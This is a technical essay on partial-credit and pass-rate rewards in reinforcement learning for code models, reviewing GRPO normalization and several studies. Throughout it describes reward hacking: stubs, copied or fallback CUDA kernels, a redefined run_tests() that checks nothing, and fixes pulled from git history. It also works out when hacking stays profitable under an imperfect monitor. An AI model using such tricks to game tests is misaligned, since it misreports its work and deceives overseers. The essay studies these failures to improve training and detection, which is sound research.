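On the staged scales, a lone stub among fifteen crashed programs got the same advantage however far its reward lay above theirs. If the stub earns c and the crashed programs earn 0, the credit cancels:

(c − c/16) / (c√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

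A lone full pass gets no larger an advantage than that, so a credit of 0.02 has as much effect as one of 0.2. *SPPO* (2026) shows that when a reward has two values, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), where s is the share of successes in the group. In the groups of 32 that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used, a lone clean run gets √31, or 5.57. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator noticeably reduces this advantage only when the credit is about as small as the constant.

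The size of the credit matters when a group includes a full pass. With one full pass, one stub and fourteen crashes, the stub's advantage is +0.51 for a credit of 0.2 and −0.18 for a credit of 0.02. So whether a small credit is harmless depends on how often such groups occur.

Suppose a group holds one stub and fifteen honest attempts, with p at 5% and q at 50% as before. In 46% of such groups, no honest attempt passes. Averaged over all groups, the stub's advantage is about +0.28 even as the credit shrinks towards zero, as long as the credit is still large enough that the added constant doesn't matter. Training therefore reinforces the stub, even though its average reward is lower than an honest attempt's. The stub's average advantage turns negative only when honest attempts pass more than about 8.5% of the time.

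An experiment outside programming fits this account. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with GRPO and added a small reward at each step, equal to a coefficient times the change in a potential. The software pooled the steps from all attempts at a task, up to 200 steps in total, and normalized each step's reward within that pool. Varying the coefficient over a tenfold range changed little. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and training collapsed at every setting. These advantages are larger than 3.87 because the pool is larger, and a single rewarded step among 200 could have an advantage of about 14.

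Without the division, the size of the credit matters again. On average, the stub's advantage then has the same sign as its reward minus an honest attempt's reward, so the threshold of 0.095 holds.

Two papers tested this change on other kinds of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. With the division, both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the quality gap is ten times larger in the first. In a test on open-ended tasks, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that dropping the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

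Neither paper tested giving credit for code that runs, but their results suggest why a setting that is harmless with an outcome-only reward might become harmful when a designer adds partial credit. At 0.2, the stub is above the threshold with or without the division, so the division doesn't cause the whole problem.

### Copied kernels

A related failure occurred when Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, in Nvidia's CUDA language. In each task, the model gets a working reference written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and must write faster CUDA code that computes the same thing.

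They first explored credit for compiling or executing. The model over-optimized for it and wrote kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. The paper gives no numbers for these runs. The final reward has no such stages: an incorrect kernel gets 0, and a correct one gets

0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model found other ways to collect this reward. It copied the PyTorch reference into its answer, or defined its program as a subclass of the reference with nothing added. It also put a broken CUDA kernel inside a try-except block, which lets a Python program continue after an error. When the kernel failed, the except branch called PyTorch instead, so the program neither crashed nor gave a wrong result.

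A plain copy of the reference runs at the same speed, so it earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. A genuine kernel that is correct but half as fast earns 0.8. Copying takes no skill in CUDA, yet it earns more than any genuine kernel slower than the reference.

Baronio and colleagues blame the normalization for how quickly this spread. When the model can't write a correct kernel, the hacked kernels are probably the only answers in the group with any reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then reinforces them disproportionately. If one of the 16 answers to a task is a copy and the other fifteen fail, the copy gets the same advantage as the lone stub.

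Their first fix was to start from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could write enough correct kernels to compete with the copies. This wasn't enough, because on tasks that combine several operations, the model rewrote the ones that needed little compute and left the most compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The team then gave 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or contained `try`, `except`, or `pass`, the keyword that marks an empty class body.

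They also repaired the harness by running the model's kernel before the reference. Previously, the reference ran first, and the model's kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass.

Some direct evidence supports the idea that hacks spread when the honest task is too hard for the model. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas". The reward was a weighted average of the score on those rules and a bonus for using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The table gives the number of training steps until half of the answers contained the word.

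| How the rules were scored | The model's score on the rules | Steps until half the answers had the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

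The word spread fastest when the model could not improve on the rules, and slowest when it could improve gradually. These are single runs of a small model writing prose, so the exact step counts mean little, but the order fits the idea that the two rewards compete for the same updates. For code, this suggests that credit for running will dominate training first on problems where the model cannot pass every test.

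Prime Intellect also tested whether a trick can be too rare to learn. In a separate experiment on stories about an ancient forest, the model used the word "Tuesday" in 0.16% of its answers before training. After 100 training steps with a bonus for that word, 47.7% of answers contained it. The low starting rate delayed the increase but did not prevent it.

### A repair controller that stopped submitting

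In a 2026 Stanford course project, adding small rewards for good habits reduced a system's score to zero. The students left a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, unchanged and trained a tiny controller to direct it in repairing buggy Python programs. At each of up to 20 steps, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as asking for an edit, generating a new test, running the tests or submitting. In the basic version, the controller received a reward of 1 for submitting a program that passed the available tests and 0 otherwise.

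The dense version added eight terms meant to encourage careful checking. The controller earned 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each test that stopped failing, 0.05 for adding a valid test and another 0.10 if the new test caught the bug. Small penalties discouraged repetition, syntax errors and submitting without testing.

| Reward | Share of 29 held-out problems solved | Steps spent running tests | Steps spent submitting | Average episode length |
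|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.736 | 8–9% | 15% | 6.4 |
| Outcome minus a charge for computing used | 0.782 | 8% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Outcome plus eight dense terms | 0.000 | 31% | 4% | 14.5 |

All five training runs with the dense reward ended at zero. Four of them had first reached 0.8 to 0.9 on a sample of the problems, so the controller had learned the task in those runs. Submitting ended the episode, so the controller could earn no further bonuses. Seven new tests that each caught the bug would earn 1.05, more than a correct submission, but only while the bug was still there. The controller therefore probably ended at zero more because it stopped submitting than because it couldn't repair the code.

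The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the collapse happened anyway. Other reward terms could still be exploited. For example, the reward for a test that stopped failing had no matching penalty for when the test began to fail again, so the shaping theorem's guarantee did not cover it.

The project was very small. The controller had 6,729 parameters and trained for about 4,000 steps per run, and the students tried only one set of bonuses. They did not train the language model itself, so the result is weak evidence of how a language model would respond to such bonuses. A single call to the unchanged model, with no controller, solved 79.3% of the problems, slightly more than any trained controller did. The project's record is unusually easy to read, because each action has a name and one can count how often the controller chose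 it.

### Outcome-only rewards get gamed too

A defender of partial credit can reply that removing it does not stop models from cheating. The copied kernels are some evidence of this, since a copy counts as correct. *Steering RL Training* (2025) provides a clearer case. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program that passed its tests earned 3 points, and an answer in the right code format earned another 0.5. Nearly every answer had the right format, so in practice the reward depended only on passing the tests.

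The experimenters deliberately left one loophole open. The harness checked each program by calling a function named `run_tests()`, and the prompt mentioned that name. If the model's program defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one, so a program could pass by defining a test function that checked nothing.

Before training, the model overrode the test function with its own, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one such answer every four steps. The trick became common after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, 79% of answers to new problems passed only the model's own test function, and another 14% were correct but still overrode the original. When the experimenters trained on the same problems with the loophole closed, the rate stayed near 0%.

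The two-sum stub earns 0 under a sound outcome-only reward, but adding two lines that redefine `run_tests()` exploits the loophole and earns it the same reward as a correct solution. No threshold on partial credit can prevent this, because the harness records a full pass.

The experimenters then tried monitors that flag suspicious answers. A perfect monitor, which had the true test results, reduced the rate of the trick to about 0% when they penalized flagged answers and to 0.9% when they left those answers out of the update. Models trained either way solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the experimenters.

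An imperfect monitor can leave a model with the same kind of incentive that produced the stub. If the monitor catches nine hacks in ten and the penalty takes away the 3 points for passing, a hack earns 0.5 nine times and 3.5 once, or 0.8 on average. An honest failure earns 0.5, so hacking remains the better choice for a model that can't solve the problem. In the experiment, hacking emerged this way in one run with a 90%-accurate monitor. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also punish honest programs more severely when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

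A monitor's success did not depend on accuracy alone. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it kept use of the trick at 0%. The experimenters suspect the probe detected something that precedes the hack, but they did not test this. *Steering RL Training* used three training runs per condition, and in most runs the model either did not hack or hacked heavily, so small differences between monitors mean little. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds two non-coding environments in which Qwen3-4B also learned to hack, one of them a medical chat where flattery earned reward.

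EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on code with exploitable checks, using many variants of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The presence of a loophole therefore does not reliably predict how soon a model will use it. The function's name in the LeetCode prompt may have made that loophole easier to find, although the prompt did not tell the model that it could replace the function.

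### Flaws in the credit and flaws in the tests

These cases involve two faults that need different repairs. The reward rule was at fault when Qwen3-4B printed "0" in Lua, because it gave 0.2 for an answer the harness had correctly recorded as wrong. When the same model replaced `run_tests()`, the rule was sound, but the tests were at fault because the harness recorded a pass that had not happened.

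The two faults also look different in the training records. When the credit is flawed, the count of full passes is still accurate, so plotting the two separately shows the credit rising while full passes lag. Flawed tests raise the count of full passes too, which makes the training curve look like success. Detecting this requires a second set of tests that the model cannot access.

Agents that work on whole software projects have more places to look for an answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that some models retrieved the official fix from a project's Git version history, and others copied the missing function from a leftover build folder. The team deleted the history that revealed the fixes, the build files and the duplicate source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so a model's edits to the tests could not affect the result.

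| What the model did | Where the fault lay | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed "0" to earn 0.2 | Credit | Dropping the credit, or keeping it below the threshold and not dividing by the standard deviation |
| Collected testing bonuses and never submitted | Credit | Dropping the bonuses, or charging for undone progress |
| Hard-coded the public samples | Credit for tests with visible answers | Scoring on hidden tests only |
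| Copied or fell back on the reference | Tests | Rules that give 0 for the borrowed code |
| Passed with leftover output in memory | Tests | Running the model's code before the reference |
| Replaced the test function | Tests | Keeping the tests where the program cannot change them |
| Looked up the official fix | Tests | Removing the fix from the environment |

Neither repair would have fixed the other problem. A sealed harness would still have given 0.2 to the program that printed "0", and removing partial credit would not have protected `run_tests()`.

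Hidden tests remove the reward for hard-coding but don't necessarily end the behaviour. *X-Coder* (2026) trained a model on the fraction of tests passed, then examined 700 answers the model gave to LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained a hack. In 56 the model had hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and in four it printed a constant or made some other trivial guess. The hacks added almost nothing to the benchmark score, because 59 of the sixty answers failed every hidden test and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm.

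Stricter rules can make matters worse if they also make the honest task harder. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", expecting it to conflict with the hidden word, "silver". The rule lowered the score the model could reach on the visible task, and the hidden word spread more than before. Banning particular code constructs carries a similar risk. One correct way to repair the KeyError program is to put the lookup in a try-except block that sets the position to None when the key is missing, but the repaired program would earn 0 under the rule that stopped the copied kernels.

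## Paying for the share of tests passed: a controlled comparison

The Lua models earned credit for any program that finished without an error, even one that printed "0" for every input. A pass-rate reward, equal to the fraction of tests a program passes, gives that program credit only for the inputs where 0 is the right answer. It can also rank the programs in a group when none of them passes every test. It might therefore keep the benefit of partial credit and avoid most of the harm. Li and colleagues tested this by training the same models with the pass-rate reward and with the outcome-only reward, changing nothing else.

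### How the comparison worked

The comparison used three open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate R1's answers; Qwen3-4B; and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only one that is not a reasoning model. The training set had 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 newer problems from the same sources. Each update used 64 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Training ran for 768 updates, so each problem came up about 14 times.

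Li and colleagues used each batch of rollouts for only one update and left out the KL penalty. Under the outcome-only reward, a group in which every program failed therefore had no effect on the model, which makes this a clean test of whether partial credit lets the model learn from such groups.

They trained the first model twice with each reward, once with GRPO and once with a related method called reinforce leave-one-out, or RLOO. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group:

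Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other rollouts)

For a group of 16, RLOO's advantage is 16/15 times the distance from the group mean, so the practical difference from GRPO is that RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one program passes two of ten tests and the other fifteen programs pass none. GRPO gives the first program an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give a lone full pass. RLOO gives it +0.2, a fifth of the +1 it would give a lone full pass. If the pass-rate reward failed only because GRPO inflates small differences, it should do better under RLOO.

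### Faster at first, but no better at the end

The table reports pass@1, the chance that a single program is a full pass, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs is. Li and colleagues sampled 16 programs per test problem, so pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one full pass.

| Model and algorithm | Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Outcome-only | 40.6% | 57.6% |
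| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Pass-rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Pass-rate, harder tests count more | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | Pass-rate for 256 steps, then outcome-only | 40.6% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | Outcome-only | 41.0% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | Pass-rate | 40.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Outcome-only | 46.4% | 59.1% |
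| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Pass-rate | 44.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | Outcome-only | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | Pass-rate | 22.8% | 28.8% |

For the main model under GRPO, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead shrank to 0.3 points by the end. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division amplifies partial passes while full passes are scarce, which would speed up early training without changing the final result.

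The outcome-only reward produced higher pass@16 in all four direct comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. For the main model under GRPO, the two rewards produced equal pass@1, but the pass-rate reward produced lower pass@16, so its successes were concentrated on fewer problems. On the problems each model solved at least once, the pass-rate model succeeded on about 74% of attempts, compared with 70% for the outcome-only model.

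Li and colleagues report no repeat runs and no significance test, but some of their counts can be used for a rough test. On the test set, the main model solved 15 problems only when trained with the outcome-only reward and 8 only when trained with the pass-rate reward. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time. The same reward also did better in all four pass@16 comparisons. If the reward made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all four would agree one time in eight. They aren't fully independent, because they share the same test problems.

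In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their training with three random seeds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between runs on LiveCodeBench was about 0.7 to 1.0 points. If Li and colleagues' runs varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points. The pass@1 gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 points would then be noise, and the 2.2-point deficit for Qwen3-4B would be borderline. The experiment is good evidence against a large gain from the pass-rate reward, but only weak evidence that the reward does harm.

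Of the 3,521 training problems, both versions of the main model solved 2,650 and neither solved 774. The outcome-only version alone solved 52, and the pass-rate version alone solved 45. After about 14 visits to each problem, the pass-rate reward had therefore not helped the model solve more problems than the outcome-only reward had. Partial credit is usually justified as a way to help with problems the model can't yet solve, where outcome-only rewards are sparse.

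The two variants in the table address obvious objections. One objection is that a program can get most of its credit from easy tests. Li and colleagues estimated each test's difficulty from how often programs written by three models, including the main model, passed it. They sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard, and gave the hard ones more weight. This did not help. However, they were approximating a scheme from Xiaomi's MiMo model whose details are not public, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that a different correction for the number of easy tests does make partial credit useful.

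The other variant starts with partial credit and switches to the outcome-only reward after the early gains. Sijwali and Saha's scheduled run used the reverse order, while an earlier project, DELTA, used the same order as a warm-up on synthetic tasks. At pass@16, this variant finished within one test problem of the plain outcome-only run. Starting with partial credit therefore made little difference to the final result here.

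### What the extra signal did to the model

Li and colleagues found that the pass-rate reward was dense, so its failure can't be explained by programs tending to pass all of their tests or none, which would make the reward nearly binary. Among groups with at least two different rewards (the others have no effect), 77.5% contained three or more distinct values. In these groups, 47.2% of programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The fault therefore had to lie in the direction of the updates.

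To measure the direction, they took an early checkpoint from the pass-rate run and collected groups of programs in which none passed every test. For each problem, they generated solutions with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and kept the problem only if at least one solution passed every test. This left 392 problems, each with sixteen failed programs and one correct reference solution that was not used in training.

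They then made one small GRPO update on each group and compared the reference's log-probability before and after. For a small enough step of size η, the change is roughly

Δ ≈ η × Σ Aᵢ (gᵢ · g*)

Here gᵢ is the gradient that makes rollout i more likely, g* is the gradient that makes the reference more likely, and their dot product measures how closely they align. A program that resembles the reference has a large dot product, so the update makes the reference more likely if the program's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Since the advantages sum to zero, whatever all sixteen programs share with the reference cancels, and only the differences between them affect the reference's likelihood.

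Δ was close to zero on most of the 392 problems. When Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the reference to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the reference became noticeably more likely under either type of reward. They also ran the update for one rollout at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some rollouts moved the model towards the reference and others moved it away, and these effects largely cancelled.

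The probe measures only one step from one checkpoint, so it could miss small effects that add up over hundreds of steps. It also tracks only one correct program, so it might show no change if the model became more likely to solve the problem another way. The test with the added copy shows that the probe can detect a change, but that copy was a reworded version of the reference, which is about the easiest case to detect.

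The cancellation also explains only part of the results, because it doesn't account for the pass-rate reward doing worse at pass@16, if that deficit is real. In a group without a full pass, the outcome-only reward has exactly zero effect, so a near-zero effect from the pass-rate reward should make the two rewards perform about the same.

Groups that do contain a fully correct program may account for the rest. For example, suppose a two-sum group has one correct program, ten copies of the list-of-slots program and five with the KeyError. Under the outcome-only reward, the correct program gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. Under the pass-rate reward, the correct program gets +0.89, each list-of-slots program gets +0.65 and each KeyError program gets −1.48. The pass-rate reward thus reinforces each of the ten programs that pass nine tests almost as strongly as the one that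 passes all ten.

### Wrong approaches that outscore near misses

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a sound idea receives the lower reward. The task is to compute, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. For a grid containing 2, 3 and 4, the answers are 12, 8 and 6.

One of the model's programs multiplied all the numbers together and divided the product by each cell. Division doesn't work reliably on remainders, so the program had to keep the full product, which can have a huge number of digits on a large grid. It passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time. Another program in the same group was closer to the reference solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. GRPO therefore gave the larger advantage to the first program, whose approach could not be made fast enough, and penalized the second, which needed a repair.

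To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference and name the cause of the failure. They classified a program as taking the wrong approach if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic, was fitted to the tests, or was too slow. They classified it as fixable if it was close to the reference and needed only a small patch.

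Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both wrong approaches and fixable programs. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable program. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one, so the update made that wrong approach more likely and that fixable program less likely.

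The pass rate still carries some information, since the best fixable program scored at least as high as the best wrong approach in the other 63.5% of mixed groups. The bar for the 57.4% is also low, because a group of sixteen needs only one program of each kind to count.

The labels also depend on the judge. Its instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced its verdict. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with the pass rate hidden, with two stricter sets of instructions, and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge.

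| Instructions to the judge | Wrong approach scored highest: DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong approach scored highest: GPT-5.4 | Opposed pushes: DeepSeek-R1 | Opposed pushes: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 29% | 57% | 23% |
| Pass rate hidden | 37% | 34% | 42% | 27% |
| Strong evidence needed for "wrong approach" | 32% | 36% | 22% | 21% |
| More sceptical of near misses | 37% | 37% | 39% | 24% |

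The pass rate ranks a wrong approach highest in about a third of mixed groups regardless of the judge or instructions used, so the first finding holds. The second finding does not hold at its original size of 57%, which came from the judge and wording that produced the most conflict. Most of the alternatives give between a fifth and a quarter.

It is also debatable whether a slow program is a wrong approach. Zheng and colleagues took programs that had exceeded a time or memory limit on hard LiveCodeBench problems and gave them a hundred times as long to run. Between 16% and 40% of them passed every test, depending on the training setting. Writing a correct but slow program may be a useful step for a model that would otherwise write nothing correct, or it may become a habit that keeps the model from finding the fast algorithm. Li and colleagues assume the second in their labels.

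The pass-rate and outcome-only rewards both give the two-sum program with the KeyError 0, but they affect its group differently. Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts, fourteen have the faulty lookup, one is the list-of-slots program and one is the stub.

| Program | Pass rate | Outcome-only advantage | Pass-rate advantage, GRPO | Pass-rate advantage, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of t + 1 slots | 0.9 | 0 | +3.78 | +0.89 |
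| Stub | 0.2 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| Each KeyError program | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.07 |

The outcome-only reward doesn't change the probability of any program in this group. The pass-rate reward raises the probability of the stub and lowers the probability of fourteen programs that each need one lookup changed. It rightly raises the probability of the list-of-slots program, which has most of the solution.

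Li and colleagues' labels may even miss cases of this kind. Their judge had a separate category for obvious runtime and formatting errors, and they list which categories count as wrong approaches but not which count as fixable.

### Partial credit as an average of binary rewards

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar result with a different kind of partial credit and a larger model. Their programming problems had tests of widely varying size, so a slow algorithm might pass the small tests and time out on the large ones. They defined a family of binary rewards. R₂ is 1 if a program passes every test with an input of up to about 100 characters, R₃ raises the limit to 1,000, and so on up to R₆ at a million. The strictest, R∞, requires passing every test.

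Their shaped reward pays a sixth for each of these six thresholds a program clears. Take a two-sum program that tries every pair of numbers with two nested loops, and suppose it is fast enough for inputs of up to 10,000 characters. It earns

(R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅ + R₆ + R∞) / 6 = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1/2

The staged scale is therefore the average of six binary rewards, one per threshold. The ordinary pass rate is also an average of binary rewards, but with one per test.

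The two averages can give the same program very different rewards. The list-of-slots program passes nine of the ten tests and fails the one with the negative number. If that test is one of the shortest, the program clears no threshold and earns 0. If it is the only test longer than a million characters, the program earns 5/6. The KeyError program earns 0 from every reward in the family, so any average of those rewards is also 0.

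Zheng and colleagues use the identity to argue that shaping only recombines test results and adds no information about why a program failed. They illustrate this with a simplified form of training that maximizes reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The best policy multiplies each program's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under the shaped reward, the best policy is the rescaled geometric mean of the policies that are best for each of the six binary rewards.

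With β set to 0.25, the multiplier is 54.6 for a correct program, 7.4 for the nested loops and 1 for the KeyError program. Under R∞ alone, the nested loops would also get 1. So the shaped reward produces a compromise between a model trained only on small tests and one trained on all of them. Zheng and colleagues offer the calculation as intuition, not as a description of their training, which used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and has no KL term.

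Before testing the shaped reward, they trained separate models for each threshold. On hard problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on tests of up to 1,000 characters exceeded a time or memory limit in 17.3% of its answers and was wrong or crashed in 37.5%. A model trained on all tests exceeded a limit in only 8.7% but was wrong or crashed in 49.0%, so the stricter tests had mostly replaced slow programs with incorrect ones. On the full benchmark, the two models solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.7% and 61.6%.

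The shaped reward showed the same trade-off, with a smoother training signal but no improvement in the final solve rate. A continuous version, which bases the reward on the logarithm of the length of the shortest input a program fails on, did slightly worse. Each version had one run.

Averaging the six rewards adds no information to them, but most training runs use only R∞, and the shaped reward adds the results on smaller tests to that. In a group where every program fails some large test, the shaped reward can give the nested loops and the KeyError program different scores, while R∞ gives them the same score. The argument therefore applies more to where training ends up than to how it starts. The 32B model could also already solve roughly three in ten hard problems, and a model with almost no successes might respond differently.

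The same team did use partial credit earlier in its pipeline, to teach the model to call a Python tool that tests a program on large inputs. The penalty for a failed answer was 0.2 if the model had used that tool and 1 if it had used no tool. The team then kept only the correct attempts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and ran the final stage with a binary reward. This filtering discards stubs and other failures that received partial credit, but Zheng and colleagues did not compare their pipeline with one that skipped the shaped stage.

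### Where partial credit did better

*Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) reports the opposite result. The reward is the pass rate when a program passes some tests, −1 when it passes none and −2 when it fails to execute. According to the paper, agents trained with this reward did consistently better than agents trained with a binary reward, and learned faster and more stably. The results tables have no row for the binary reward, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

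Their agent edits the prompt for a code model that never changes, rather than writing code itself. At each step it can leave the prompt alone, alter some of its words, or have another model rewrite it. It receives only a numerical summary of the prompt, not the program or the error message. The KeyError program would score −2 here, well below the stub's 0.2, but the penalty would apply to the prompt edit that preceded it. The code model would be as likely as before to use a dictionary on the next step.

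This removes much of the danger that Li and colleagues found, because the code model can't learn to write stubs or brute-force programs. A partial pass is also more useful, since the agent can keep a promising prompt and try again within the same episode. These retries count toward the headline scores. The paper's Pass@1 treats a problem as solved if any step produces a full pass, so it is closer to a score for several attempts than for one.

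With the code model CodeT5+, the trained agent solved 57.58% of 500 short Python problems, compared with 31.12% when the same three edits were chosen at random. The difference shows the value of learning which edit to use, but neither result shows how much the shaped reward contributed.

The reward has a loophole that the agent apparently didn't exploit. It adds up the scores of all steps, and a full pass ends the episode. Ten steps at a pass rate of 0.67 would total 6.7, whereas solving the problem on the first step earns 1. The Stanford repair controller stopped submitting under a similar incentive, but this agent has only three ways to edit a prompt, so it has much less control over whether the next program passes.

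Flawed tests may be a better reason to use partial credit. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) trained models to write code directly and found that dense rewards beat sparse ones on LiveCodeBench with two collections of tests. The gains were larger without the step that removes invalid tests. If one of the ten two-sum tests has the wrong expected answer, a correct program passes nine and gets 0 from the outcome-only reward but 0.9 from the pass rate. Li and colleagues' tests for LeetCode problems had been checked against known solutions, so their models had less to gain from this protection.

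Partial credit also did well when each part of the score covered every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained models to write programs along with the annotations that let a verifier prove them correct. The verifier breaks the proof into obligations, separate statements that must each hold, and the reward counts how many the verifier can prove. On code generation, this reward reached 93.5%, against 71.0% for a binary reward with the same environment, settings and number of steps. On a second task, repairing annotations, its lead was smaller, at 76.7% to 75.2%.

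For two-sum, a proof that the function returns the correct pair has to hold for all lists, so the stub cannot be proved correct by returning a constant that happens to be right for some of them. This may be why the count of proved obligations was a better guide than that of passed tests, though the small gain on annotation repair suggests that the task also matters.

Li and colleagues tested only competition-style Python problems, not agents that edit whole software projects. For those agents, the raw pass rate has another flaw, which is that it rewards them for tests that passed before they changed anything. Suppose a project has 100 tests for existing behaviour and 12 for a requested feature. An agent that changes nothing passes 100 of 112, or 89%, and earns most of the reward. *CodeLift* (2026) identifies this as one of several imbalances in pass-rate rewards for such agents.

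*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) keeps the pass rate as the reward but gives 0 to an agent that breaks any existing test. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of the requested checks the agent satisfies, so three of twelve gives 0.25. The agent that changes nothing now gets 0. An agent that satisfies all twelve checks but breaks one existing test also gets 0, which brings back the all-or-nothing scoring of near misses that partial credit was meant to soften.

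## Giving harder tests more weight

In competition problems, as in software projects, easy tests often far outnumber the rest. In *VeRPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a test easy if more than 80% of a model's programs pass it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of competition problems, over 90% of the tests were easy before training. The same was true of 58% of the problems in CodeContests and 57% of a sample from a third collection, PrimeIntellect.

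The model probably solves some of these problems nearly every time, which makes all their tests easy, so the figures overstate how often easy tests outweigh hard ones. Where that happens, a pass-rate reward mostly reflects performance on the easy tests. The problems in VeRPO's training set have 104 tests on average. If a problem has 100 tests and 95 are easy, a program that passes all the easy tests and none of the hard ones earns 0.95, and passing one hard test adds only 0.01.

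Li and colleagues gave each hard test more weight, but this did not help. Two other groups adjusted for both the difficulty of the tests and the number of easy ones.

### Points for each level of difficulty

The earlier scheme comes from Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model MiMo. *MiMo* (2025) borrows it from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where organisers divide each problem into subtasks and award points for each one. Xiaomi's team had several models attempt every problem, then grouped the tests into difficulty levels by how often the models' programs passed them.

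Each level has a fixed number of points, and the team tried two rules for awarding them. Under the strict rule, a program gets a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels. The soft rule splits a level's points equally among its tests, and the program gets a share for each test it passes.

In a problem with ten tests, 90% of rollouts might pass each of the first eight and 10% might pass each of the last two. One program passes all eight easy tests and neither hard one. Another passes four easy tests and both hard ones. The first program has the higher pass rate, 0.8 to 0.6. If the easy and hard levels are each worth half the points, the soft rule gives the first program 0.5 and the second 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The strict rule gives the first 0.5 and the second nothing, because the second fails some easy tests.

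Both rules give the two hard tests together the same weight as the eight easy ones, and adding more easy tests would not change that balance. The strict rule also requires a program to pass the easy tests before it earns credit for the hard ones. That suits a program that works on small inputs and times out on large ones, but it is harsh on a program that solves the hard part and mishandles an empty list.

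*MiMo*'s evidence for either rule is a figure with training curves, and the text gives no scores for the comparison. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score on one version of LiveCodeBench from 52.3% to 57.8%. That training also covered 100,000 maths problems and used several changes to GRPO, so the gain can't be credited to the difficulty levels.

### How VeRPO sets the weights

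VeRPO replaces the fixed levels with a weight for each test, which it recalculates for every group from the programs in that group. If ρⱼ is the share of those programs that pass test j, the weight is

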